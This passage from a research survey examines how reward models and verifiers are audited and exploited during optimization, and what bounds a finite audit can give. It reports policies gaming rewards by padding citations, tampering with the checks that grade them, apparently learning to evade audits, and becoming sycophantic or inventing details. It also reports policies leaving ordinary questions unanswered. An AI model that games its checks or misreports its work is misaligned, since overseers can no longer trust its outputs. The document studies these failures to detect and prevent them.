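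The researchers then built verifiers with known defects to serve as the reward model. One, the sufficiency verifier, checks whether the features an explanation cites are enough to determine the decision. It doesn't penalize extra features, so an explanation that lists every feature gets full marks.

Before training, they audited each verifier on explanations written to be faithful, incomplete, padded or wrong. Their main measure is selection error, the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations with different true rewards, counting a tie as half an error. They also recorded whether the verifier's scores were too high or too low on average. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps. The table gives the true reward on 96 held-out cases, with both results where they trained twice. The starting model scored 0.731.

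| Verifier | Average error | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Random mistakes on 5% of features | too low | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Random mistakes on 15% of features | too low | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random mistakes on 30% of features | too low | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Ignores irrelevant citations (recall only) | too high | 0.132 | 0.692 |
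| Sufficiency | too high | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the stated decision | too high | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The last verifier chose no better than chance but did less harm than the sufficiency verifier. The training method compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model almost always stated the right decision, so all the responses in a group usually got the same score and the model learned nothing from them. This happened on 137 of the 150 steps.

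Arunkumar and colleagues therefore fitted

lost true reward ≈ slope × selection error × share of steps on which scores differed within a group

where the loss is relative to training with the exact verifier. The slope was 1.81 for verifiers that scored too high and 0.77 for those that scored too low. With a selection error of 0.2 and differing scores on half of the steps, the predicted loss is 0.18 for a verifier that scores too high and 0.08 for one that scores too low.

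Their explanation is that a verifier that scores too high often rewards a bad habit that the policy can keep strengthening. In the two sufficiency runs, the number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. A verifier that scores too low mostly fails to reward good explanations, which wastes training but does not give the policy a new target.

The evidence for the two slopes is thin. They come from six and seven training runs, and the researchers fitted them after the runs finished. In a second implementation, with different software and hardware and two language models, the slopes were 0.57 and 0.18 from four runs each, a ratio of 3.2 (95% interval 1.0 to 10.5). Training against the sufficiency verifier lowered true reward in all ten new runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of 0.22. The audit predicted the direction of the harm and roughly which verifiers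 would be more harmful, but not the size of the harm.

The audit also benefited from including padded explanations, the flaw that training later exploited. An auditor who had not thought of padding might have measured a much smaller selection error. Selection error is an average over pairs, so rare errors barely change it, as with ranking accuracy. In the earlier example, where a kind of response has probability 1 in 10,000, the reward model ranks about 0.02% of random pairs wrongly. The fitted formula would predict a loss of less than 0.0004, even though reinforcement learning could make that kind half of the policy's output.

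Even an exact reward can fail to show the harm if it is summarized too coarsely. In tests on real access rules, the model trained against the sufficiency verifier had the highest overall score. It still cited nearly every feature, but the overall score favored indiscriminate citation on these rules.

### Errors among the best responses

Zhang and colleagues' theory explains why accuracy at high scores matters most, and they also derive how fast training comes to depend on those scores. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 under the base policy, KL-penalized training weights a response with score u in proportion to exp(u/β), where β is the KL penalty. At β = 0.1, responses with the top 10% of scores make up 63% of the optimized policy's output, at a KL divergence of 1.3 nats. At β = 0.01, the top 1% make up the same share, at 3.6 nats.

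The harm from a proxy's errors depends on the true quality of the responses it scores highest. Suppose the proxy reverses the order of the best 10% of responses and ranks the rest correctly. Its top-scoring response is then at the 90th percentile of true quality, so strong optimization still produces a policy that beats the base policy about 90% of the time. The harm would be far greater if a bad response had the top score.

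Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rewards from rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and a smaller model applied them. GPT-4.1 then refined some rubrics by looking for differences between two responses from a good model, and others by comparing responses from stronger models. The table shows how accurately each set of rubrics ranked pairs of responses and how often the policy trained with it beat a stronger Qwen model.

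| Rubrics | Accuracy on the base policy's responses | Accuracy on a stronger model's responses | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrefined | 66.2% | 40.3% | 31.3% | 21.7% |
| One good pair | 67.9% | 42.2% | 33.5% | 22.4% |
| One great pair | 66.7% | 45.8% | 36.8% | 26.5% |
| Four great pairs | 68.9% | 49.2% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 69.8% | 47.9% | 39.7% | 34.4% |

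Some accuracies are below 50% partly because ties counted as errors. An auditor who looked only at the base policy's responses would have preferred the rubrics from one good pair to those from one great pair. The stronger model's responses gave the opposite order, and so did training. But with 1,000 prompts, the 1.2-point difference on the base policy's responses could be due to chance, and accuracy on the stronger model's responses puts the last two rows in the wrong order.

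The difference was clearer with longer training. The win rate and professional benchmark scores peaked early and then fell quickly with rubrics that were unrefined or refined with a single pair, but the decline came much later with rubrics refined with four diverse great pairs. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so some of its own errors could count as improvements. This is less likely to explain the whole pattern, because the professional benchmarks use criteria from experts.

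### Repairs that pass an audit and fail under optimization

An audit may also approve a repair that later makes the policy worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained four policies at each of three length penalties, 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but accuracy on TriviaQA fell. At the strongest setting, the average reduction of 34 tokens lowered a response's penalty by 2.7 points.

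Policies trained without the length penalty kept their original accuracy and confidence, so the penalty caused the change, not RLHF itself. The penalty also made the policy's stated confidence a poorer guide to whether it was right, as the chance that a correct answer came with more confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%. The researchers suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models tend to favor answers that sound confident. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

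Lamparth and colleagues also used best-of-N to retest published repairs on five reward models. One repair adjusts the scores to remove their overall correlation with length. On one set of prompts, it reduced the average size of this correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four strongest reward models now favored shorter responses. For three of them, this new bias was larger than the original one. On a mathematics test, the repair lowered best-of-N accuracy by 3.6 points for one reward model.

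These results agree with their theorem that no score computed only on audit data can distinguish a successful repair from a harmful one. Of 30 published repairs they reviewed, 12 reported an improvement in the optimized policy with no sign of a loss. None of those 12 reported whether training had increased biases that the repair did not target.

### Different failures from equally accurate reward models

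Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama policies against two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Each ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. Two larger reward models supplied the gold labels, and language models from another family checked the results.

During training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. Gold reward leveled off but hardly fell, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty. A large rise in overstatement therefore does not necessarily mean the policy is getting worse.

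The two reward models had equal accuracy scores, but policies trained against them developed opposite faults. When asked about studies, laws and towns that do not exist, policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented details 97% to 100% of the time, up from 83% and 95% before training. Policies trained against the Llama reward model did so only 17% to 30% of the time, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before training. They typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

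By contrast, training did not make sycophancy noticeably more common, even though responses that accepted a user's wrong suggestion had an overstatement 0.37 to 1.37 standard deviations higher than responses that did not. The reward models gave both kinds about the same score, so switching to sycophantic responses would not have noticeably raised the policy's reward. To predict which flaws training will make more common, an auditor therefore has to check whether the flawed response outscores the alternatives, as well as how far its score is from the truth.

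With best-of-64, the share of proxy gain that was not real fell from 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs to 25% with 20,000 pairs and 17% with 80,000. Whether the reward model and policy shared a base model made little difference to this share, which seems to conflict with *RewardBench 2*. However, Wang and colleagues used the same preference data for all their reward models and compared ones with similar accuracy, whereas mismatched reward models and policies in *RewardBench 2* could differ in other ways too.

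### Auditing during training

An audit before training covers only the starting policy's responses, but the policy changes at every step. Auditors can instead assign gold labels to a share of the responses throughout training and use those labels to correct the reward. Each sample then comes from the current policy, so the audit is more likely to include an error as it becomes more common.

Wang and colleagues tested this with the Qwen policy and the Qwen reward model. A response that escaped the audit kept its proxy reward. For an audited response, the training reward was

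gold reward − F × (overstatement above a tolerance)

The tolerance was the 90th percentile of overstatement before training, and F set the size of the fine. They varied the audit rate while keeping the rate times F equal to 1, so rarer audits carried larger fines. The table shows how often two judge models not used in training rated the final policy's responses above the starting policy's.

| Method | Audit rate | F | Win rate |
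|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0 | – | 66.6% |
| Random audits | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Random audits, no fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| Random audits | 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| Random audits | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% |
| Length penalty, no audit | 0 | – | 60.4% |
| Lower score of two reward models, no audit | 0 | – | 61.4% |

Raising the audit rate tenfold at the same expected fine increased the win rate by 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). A 2% audit rate halved the share of proxy gain that was not real but barely improved the judged quality of the responses. One likely reason is that a few enormous fines dominated their updates and made training noisier. The length penalty and the more cautious of two reward models both did worse than no audit.

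The targeted audits checked responses that the Qwen reward model scored much higher than the Llama one. The researchers set the threshold to select 5% of the starting policy's responses, but the rate rose to 8.2% as the two reward models came to disagree more. Each targeted audit improved the win rate about as much as a random one. Responses also clustered slightly just below the threshold, as they would if the policy were learning to avoid audits. The estimated excess was 3.6 percentage points larger than under random audits, but the 95% interval ran from −0.2 to 7.6, so the difference may be due to chance.

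Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, found a much larger benefit from choosing what to audit. Their policies wrote programs or solved arithmetic puzzles, and could pass an easy-to-run check by tampering with it. A second check caught the cheating, but the researchers limited it to about a third of the responses that passed the first. Each experiment started when the policy was cheating in about a quarter of its responses.

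This training method also compares a group of responses to each prompt. In a group of 16, a cheating response gets an update of strength 3.75 if it is the only one to pass the quick check, 0.97 if eight pass and 0.25 if 15 pass. Li and colleagues therefore audited the groups with the fewest passing responses first.

On the programming task, penalizing cheating and auditing the groups with the fewest passes first brought cheating close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. With the same penalty but groups audited in random order, cheating rose to between 36% and 52% of responses by the end of the 40 steps, compared with 53% without audits. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first also used about half as many labels as random order, because the number of audits fell as cheating declined.

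The penalty for a caught cheat mattered as much as the choice of which groups to audit. An ordinary failing response got a reward of 0.5 and a passing one got 3.5. When caught cheats also got 0.5, cheating stayed at 46% even when the researchers audited the eight groups with the fewest passes. Lowering the reward for caught cheats to −2.5, as far below the failing reward as the passing reward is above it, nearly eliminated cheating. If only cheats passed in an audited group, a reward of −2.5 pushes the policy away from cheating, whereas 0.5 only removes the push toward it. The audit rate also had to be high enough. Auditing 20% of passing responses was enough in two runs, but 10% failed in both.

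Before training, Li and colleagues used about 1,000 prompts to calculate whether the first update, after the planned audits and penalties, would on balance favor or discourage cheating. The direction of this effect correctly predicted whether training would suppress cheating in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded the prediction in advance. The size of the effect was less informative, since a method with a stronger calculated effect against cheating did worse in training. They did not compare their predictions with those of a simpler rule.

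They also tried the correction used in importance sampling, which divides each caught cheat's adjustment by its probability of being audited. This correction is unbiased but noisy. With an audit probability of 28%, the reward of a caught cheat in the arithmetic task dropped to −5.94 instead of −0.8. The correction also suppressed cheating, but the final policies solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer test problems than those trained with the selective audits. An estimator that works well for a one-time measurement may therefore work poorly for training.

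The two studies got different results from random audits, probably because overstatement in the first study came in degrees, while cheating in the second was already common and close to all-or-nothing. In the second study, a random audit with a fixed penalty left too many cheats with a strong reward. Both studies used gold labels that were easy enough to collect by the thousand, and neither tested human auditors.

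Neither study tested an error that starts out rare. The audited runs of Wang and colleagues produced 512 responses per step, or about 307,000 over 600 steps. If an error stays at a rate of 1 in 10,000, about 31 of these responses contain it, and a 2% audit would catch 0.6 of them on average. If training raises the rate to 10%, the same audit would catch about one per step. Repeated audits can therefore detect a rare error once optimization has made it common, but they offer little protection against one that stays rare and does great harm each time.

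### Why a stronger optimizer can find more

As with adversarial search, the largest overstatement that one optimizer finds is a lower bound on what a stronger one could find, provided the stronger one can produce every policy that the weaker one can. It does not put a lower bound on the damage the stronger one would do. In the earlier example, true reward fell and then recovered at larger N.

In several of the experiments, new errors appeared as optimization continued. In one run by Wang and colleagues, 7% of the proxy gain was not a real improvement at step 50, and 39% was not at step 600. With the Qwen policy and reward model, heavy formatting accounted for about a third of the excess overstatement by the end of training, but it contributed nothing under best-of-256, which can only choose among responses that the starting policy already writes.

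Stopping training early can also make a failing method look successful. In one run, Li and colleagues combined a 10% audit rate with a very large penalty. Cheating fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20, then rose to 10.2% by the end of the run. When they continued training, cheating reached 44.9% within ten more steps.

### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that the same problem can pass a company's release tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check: tests on fixed datasets, safety tests, conversations with expert testers, and a trial with a small number of users.

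The fixed tests of the model's behavior were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made them part of the release process. Some expert testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' doubts because the signals from the user trial were positive.

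That trial was a weak check on this error because its measures included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added as a training signal. If users tend to reward agreement, the training signal and the test share that bias, and a more sycophantic model can do better on both. The trial's other measures, including side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, also depended on what users liked.

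Testing each change separately did not reveal the problem either. OpenAI reports that the new reward and the changes to memory and training data had each looked beneficial on their own. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI published no figures for how much each change contributed or how much more sycophantic the model became, so the error rate and the damage can't be estimated from this case.

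OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, and by Sunday ordinary use had shown it that the model was not behaving as intended. By then the update was live in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

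## What a finite audit can guarantee against a strong optimizer

OpenAI found out how the GPT-4o update behaved only after releasing it. A developer would rather label a few thousand responses from the base policy and use them to bound in advance how many errors optimization could cause. Such bounds exist, but each depends on a restriction on the optimizer or the errors.

### From the base policy to best-of-N

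Let d be the probability that a response from the base policy is an error. Best-of-N can return an error only if at least one of its N draws is an error. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − d)^N, which is at most N × d. This bound covers the worst case, in which errors always outscore other responses, so the auditor doesn't need to know how the reward model scores them. It also holds on average over prompts, even if all the errors occur on a few of them.

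If an auditor checks 3,000 labels and finds no errors, the rule of three implies that the error rate d is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Best-of-16 then returns an error at most 1.6% of the time. For best-of-N with N = 1,000, the upper bound N × d is 100%, and even the exact formula gives 63%, so the audit guarantees almost nothing. To keep the bound at 1% for N = 1,000, the auditor would need to check 300,000 labels and find no errors.

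Checking the winners takes far fewer labels. As in the earlier example, if 300 winners of best-of-1,000 are all good, they give the same 1% limit. This result also gives a looser limit for larger N. Drawing 2,000 responses is the same as drawing two sets of 1,000 and choosing between their winners, so best-of-2,000 errs at most twice as often as best-of-1,000. The limit is therefore 2% for best-of-2,000, 10% for best-of-10,000, and a useless 100% for best-of-100,000. The result does not extend to smaller N, where winners more often have ordinary scores that the audit did not cover.

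### Policies limited only by KL divergence

Best-of-N has this guarantee because it cannot make any response more than N times as probable as it was under the base policy. A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection, because a policy can make a few responses far more probable while its average divergence stays small.

Let p be the probability of an error under the optimized policy. Ignoring every difference between responses except whether they are errors can only lower the KL divergence, so

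KL ≥ p ln(p/d) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − d))

The right side equals p ln(1/d), plus (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − d)), minus the entropy −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The middle term is never negative, and the entropy is at most ln 2, its value at p = 1/2. Dropping the middle term and replacing the entropy with ln 2 gives

p ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/d)

The limit depends on the logarithm of d, so making errors rarer in the base policy lowers it very little. Halving the limit requires squaring d. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, keeping errors to 10% requires d to be about e^(−107), or 10^(−46). Confirming this by random sampling would take about 10^47 labels, with no errors found.

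A better formula would not help much, since using the exact entropy at p = 10% changes the exponent only from 107 to 103. A policy reaches the limit in the first formula exactly if it raises the total probability of errors to p and leaves the relative probabilities among errors, and among non-errors, unchanged. If d is 0.1%, a policy that returns only errors can have a KL divergence of just 6.9 nats from the base policy. So after 3,000 labels with no errors, an auditor could not rule out that a policy 10 nats from the base policy returns only errors.

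Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats. When d is 0.1%, best-of-16 returns errors at most 1.6% of the time, but some other policies with the same divergence do so 36% of the time. KL divergence alone therefore explains little of why best-of-16 is safe.

The KL penalty gives another possible limit. Under the exact solution to the penalized objective, no response becomes more than exp((highest score − average score)/β) times as probable, where both scores are for the same prompt. If the highest score is 3 points above average and β is 1, this factor is about 20, so d = 0.1% gives an error rate of at most 2%. But Lamparth and colleagues used β = 0.02 in their experiment with a length penalty, which gives a factor of e^50 when the highest score is just 1 point above average. Real training also stops short of the exact solution, so even a small factor would not be a strict guarantee.

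### Limits on the size of the loss

An error rate counts small and large overstatements of reward equally. Huang and colleagues instead bound the regret using the reward model's average squared error. For a given prompt, let ε² be the mean squared difference between proxy and true reward under the base policy, with both rewards between 0 and R.

The other main quantity is coverage, C, which measures how strongly a policy concentrates on responses that are rare under the base policy. It is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the ratio of each response's probability under that policy to its probability under the base policy. If a policy draws only from good responses that make up 1% of the base policy's output, and keeps their relative probabilities the same, C is 100.

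For any policy, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

average size of the error under the policy ≤ √(C × ε²)

If the root-mean-square error under the base policy, ε, is 0.05 and C is 100, errors under the new policy could average 0.5, ten times as much.

No selection method can avoid this problem entirely. Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the loss for any C of at least 16 that the base policy allows. For every method and every such C, there is a true reward and a reward model with error ε for which the method loses at least a quarter of √(C × ε²) compared with some policy whose coverage is at most C. In the example, the loss is at least 0.125. The method selects using only the proxy scores, which do not distinguish a good group of responses from an overrated one.

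For best-of-N, they prove that when N is large enough, regret is at most a constant multiple of

R × C × ln(R/ε) / N + √(N × ε²)

The first term covers the risk that none of the N draws is as good as the target policy's responses, and it shrinks as N grows. The second covers the reward model's errors and grows with N. At the best N, this limit is roughly proportional to ε^(2/3), so making ε 1,000 times smaller reduces the limit by a factor of about 100, while the unavoidable loss falls by a factor of 1,000.

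Huang and colleagues also prove that the loss in the second term can occur. For each N, there is a case in which best-of-N loses about √N × ε, apart from logarithmic factors, even though the target policy has low coverage. Suppose, for example, that one response in N is worthless but has a proxy reward of √N × ε, while every other response has a true and proxy reward just below that. The mean squared error is then ε². Best-of-N draws at least one worthless response about 63% of the time, and picks one whenever it does.

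With ε = 0.02 and N = 100, this means an error of 0.2 on 1% of responses and an average loss of about 0.13. Raising N to 2,500 makes it an error of 1 on one response in 2,500, with an average loss of 0.63. An audit of 500 random responses would miss the rarer error 82% of the time, and in those cases it would estimate ε as almost zero.

The theorem shows that a small average squared error cannot rule out a loss of order √N at the N a developer chooses. It does not imply that the losses from any one reward model will keep growing as √N, because the worst case is different for each N.

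Squared error is also a poor summary of rare, all-or-nothing errors. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not give the tightest limits. Suppose no error can exceed 1 and 3,000 labels reveal no errors. Then ε² is at most about 0.001, and the coverage inequality limits the average error of best-of-16 to 0.09. Multiplying the maximum error by N × d gives a tighter limit of 0.016.

Best-of-N does much better when the target policy makes no response more than a fixed number of times as probable as the base policy does. In the example with the good 1% of responses, that limit is 100. When N is a few times this limit, best-of-N's regret is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest that any method could guarantee. Its regret can be much further from that minimum when the target policy makes a few responses vastly more probable.

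### A selection rule that stays safe as N grows

In best-of-N, one number controls both how many responses the system examines and how strongly it favors high scores. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method they call inference-time pessimism. It returns each response with its base probability multiplied by a weight:

weight = (proxy reward − λ) / β, or zero if this is negative

The method chooses λ so that the weights average 1 under the base policy. The resulting policy exactly solves a reinforcement learning objective that penalizes chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence.

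In practice, the method draws N responses and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then draws N new responses, accepts each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more random draw.

Suppose 1% of responses score 1, the rest score 0, and β is 0.1. Then λ is −0.09, and the weights are 10.9 for the high-scoring responses and 0.9 for the others. The method returns a high-scoring response about 11% of the time, however many responses it draws, while best-of-1,000 returns one almost every time. The method therefore avoids most of the damage if the high-scoring responses are bad, but gives up most of the benefit if they are good.

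The largest weight also limits the error rate, as N does for best-of-N. If d is 0.1% and no weight exceeds 10.9, the method returns an error at most 1.1% of the time. The limit for best-of-N becomes weaker as N grows.

For a given β, the regret is at most a constant multiple of

√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β

provided N is more than roughly R/β, apart from a logarithmic factor. When β = ε/√C, all three terms are equal, and the guarantee matches the smallest loss that any method could guarantee, up to a constant. Drawing more responses never weakens the guarantee, although results that start out better than the guarantee can still get worse.

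The developer has to choose β without knowing ε or C, and rare errors make ε easy to underestimate. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best β is 0.001 and each term is 0.1. If an audit misses the largest errors and estimates ε as 0.001, the developer would choose a β ten times too small. The last term would then be 1, the whole range of reward if R is 1.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on grade-school mathematics problems, using a reward model called OASST. Accuracy with best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while accuracy with the pessimistic method did not fall. Good results still depended on tuning β.

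### What an assumption of light tails adds

Afrin and Shihab prove that error grows much more slowly if large errors are very rare. They assume that the probability of an error larger than t is at most exp(−t²/(2v)), after subtracting any offset shared by all responses to a prompt. Gaussian errors with variance v satisfy this assumption. With N candidates, the probability that any of them has such an error is at most N times as large. The average overstatement of the chosen response is therefore at most √(2v ln N), and the average regret compared with the best candidate is at most twice that.

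Increasing N from 100 to 10,000 raises this limit by 41%, while √N grows tenfold. The difference comes entirely from the assumption about the tail. Two reward models can have the same error variance even if only one has errors that satisfy the assumption.

The limit on regret is loose even when the assumption is true. In simulations with Gaussian errors, average regret never exceeded 12% of the limit across 120 combinations of ensemble size, error correlation and N. The theorem also covers a search that uses earlier scores to select later candidates, as long as the errors still average zero and have light tails given the search history. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated policy training can break this condition by moving the policy toward responses where the reward models are miscalibrated.

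### A certificate tested on real data

Afrin and Shihab also developed a certificate that doesn't assume light tails and needs only a known range for the scores. It applies the two-reference correction described earlier, with the same conditions on the references' errors, to pairs of responses to the same prompt. For each pair, the auditor subtracts one response's measured error from the other's, once with each reference, and multiplies the two differences. Half the average product estimates the variance of the error. Subtracting within pairs removes offsets shared by all responses to a prompt.

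They tried it on grade-school mathematics, with an exact answer checker as one reference and a learned reward model as the other. They had 80 pairs of answers, with scores limited to the range from 0 to 1. The estimated variance was small, with a median of 0.017 across 855 combinations of ensemble, scoring rule and N. But the certificate has to allow for sampling error by adding

4 × √(ln 40 / (2 × 80)) ≈ 0.61

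which is about 36 times the median estimate. In all 855 cases, the resulting limit was no better than the largest error the scale allowed. The certificate was valid but uninformative.

Afrin and Shihab calculate that reducing the sampling correction to about the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs. Even that would not make the certificate useful at N = 32. The limit on the chosen response's error is

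√(2v ln(N/0.025)) + (2/3) × ln(N/0.025)

At N = 32 the second term alone is 4.8, but no error on this scale can exceed 2. A tighter formula in the paper's appendix also gives more than 2 at N = 32, even if the auditor knows that v is exactly 0.017. The remaining problem is that knowing the range isn't enough to determine how rare the largest errors are.

Limiting the average error is easier than limiting the error on nearly every prompt. With a variance of 0.017, the coverage inequality of Huang and colleagues limits the average error for best-of-32 to about 0.53. Allowing for sampling error with 100,000 pairs raises this limit to about 0.75. Both limits are informative but weak, because a correct answer is worth only 1 on the same scale.

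### What a pool of responses cannot rule out

An auditor who labels a pool of K responses to each prompt can estimate the true reward of best-of-N for every N up to K. The estimate gives the highest-scoring response a weight of N/K, so at N = K only that response counts. With 32 responses to each of 500 prompts, the auditor has 16,000 labels, but the estimate for best-of-32 depends on only 500 of them.

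The pool cannot show how true reward changes once N exceeds the pool size. Gui and colleagues prove that for any curve of true reward against N, any pool size and any tolerance, there is a second curve that stays within that tolerance of the first for every N up to the pool size, but eventually returns to its own average under random choice.

The mixture of Gaussian and heavy-tailed errors described earlier is one such case. If one error in a million comes from the heavy-tailed distribution, then for N up to 1,000 the average true reward of best-of-N differs from the purely Gaussian case by at most 0.1% of the full range. But as N keeps growing, selection eventually becomes no better than random.

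Gui and colleagues conclude that a developer should never extrapolate a rising curve beyond the pool size. They also write that a clean audit certifies nothing beyond that size, but this is slightly too strong for error rates. Best-of-64 chooses between two best-of-32 winners, so its error rate is at most twice that of best-of-32. This bound loosens as N grows, and it doesn't imply that the curve will keep rising.

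### Repairs that look the same in every audit

Even unlimited labels may not be enough if they come from the wrong distribution. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with the four cases mentioned at the start, which have the same audit results but different outcomes after optimization. Their construction uses three numerical features of a response, which could stand for length, expressed confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, while the reward model adds all three features. The repair removes length from the sum.

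In the audit data the three features are independent, so the repair appears to remove only length. Under the base policy, however, length can be correlated with quality and confidence. When training uses the repaired score instead of the original one, the average of each of these two features changes by −1/β times its correlation with length. The table shows the four cases with β = 1. In the third row, 0.1 is an example of the correlation between length and quality, and the proof allows any small positive value.

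| Outcome of the repair | Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in true reward | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Success with a side effect | −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bias substitution | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Overcorrection | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The repair helps if the base policy's longer responses tend to be worse, but if they tend to be better, rewarding length also improves quality and the repair loses that benefit. The auditor cannot tell which is true from audit data in which length and quality are unrelated.

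The third row is an odd example of a bias that has moved, because confidence falls instead of rising. It still counts as substitution for Lamparth and colleagues, who include any change in another irrelevant feature. If the correlation of length with confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5 and the audit results would be the same, so the conclusion does not depend on whether confidence rises or falls.

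Such correlations exist in real responses. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behavior were on average about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after controlling for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favor sycophantic answers, although sycophancy did not change significantly in their training experiment.

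The theorem requires the audit distribution to differ from the base policy's, as it usually does for public benchmarks. If the audit responses come from the base policy and the auditor knows β, the auditor can reweight them exponentially to get an estimate for the optimized policy. But under strong optimization, that estimate depends on a few of the highest-scoring responses, as in importance sampling.

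A benchmark that uses only the order of the scores would also fail to detect a repair that changes their spread, and changing the spread affects reinforcement learning in the same way as changing β.

### Evidence that can separate the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that an auditor can tell the outcomes apart by examining responses from two policies, one optimized with the original reward model and one with the repaired version. The auditor compares the policies' average true reward and their average level of each irrelevant feature that the repair did not target. The proof is short because these averages define the outcomes. With a finite sample, the auditor also has to check whether each difference is larger than its sampling error.

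They recommend testing a repair with best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run, on at least two base policies from different model families. Besides true reward, they advise measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Such a test can miss a bias that nobody measured. It also compares averages, so it could miss that a repair raised the rate of a dangerous response from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

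None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed came with all of this evidence. For five, true reward fell in at least one setting, and for two of those the fall appeared when Lamparth and colleagues retested the repair. For the 12 mentioned earlier, an improvement was reported but not the effect on other biases. For the remaining 13, the optimized policy's true reward was not measured. The missing evidence does not mean that the repairs failed, and even one of the five with a reported fall improved results for four of the five reward models in the retest.

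### Which assumptions an auditor can check

Several of these guarantees require rewards to have a known maximum and minimum. A developer can enforce this for the reward model by clipping its scores, and for the labels by using a fixed scale. But on a scale from 0 to 1, a useless answer and advice that could kill someone may both get a 0. A limit on average loss on that scale therefore does not limit actual harm, and no number of labels can show how bad the worst harm would be.

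Developers can easily cap the search in best-of-N because they choose N. The calculation should also include any selection by users. If a system uses best-of-16 and a user requests five answers and keeps the most appealing one, the final answer is selected from 80 draws. With d at 0.1%, the upper bound on its error rate rises from 1.6% to 8%.

For reinforcement learning, a developer can estimate the KL divergence from the probabilities that the two policies assign to sampled responses. However, a moderate sample could miss a response that has become far more probable but still appears only once in 10,000 outputs. Even an exact KL divergence gives only the weak limit derived above. A cap on how much more probable any response can become is far more useful, and the pessimistic selection method includes one.

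An auditor cannot confirm that errors have light tails. The auditor can use labels to detect a heavy tail if enough of the sampled responses fall in it, but cannot rule out one that begins with rarer responses. The bound that grows only as √(ln N) therefore depends on an assumption about errors the auditor has not seen.

Labeling fresh responses from the optimized policy removes the need for most of these assumptions. If 3,000 random responses from the final policy contain no errors, its error rate is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, regardless of its KL divergence or how the developer trained it. The auditor can verify that the responses came from the final version of the policy and that the prompts resemble those in actual use, but verifying that the labelers recognize every error is harder.

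The developer must also account for how many policies the auditor tested. If the auditor checks 20 versions and the developer releases one with no observed errors, the upper limit on its error rate, at the same overall confidence, is about 6/n instead of 3/n. After any further training, the developer must redo the calculation with the audited policy as the base policy. Even if the audit found no errors in 3,000 labels, a policy that moves another 0.37 nats from the audited one could have an error rate of 10%.

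For very harmful errors, even a valid upper limit on the error rate may be too high. An error rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 errors in a million responses. For a 95% chance of no errors in a million responses, the rate would have to be at most about 1 in 20 million. Confirming that by random sampling would take about 60 million labeled responses with no errors among them.
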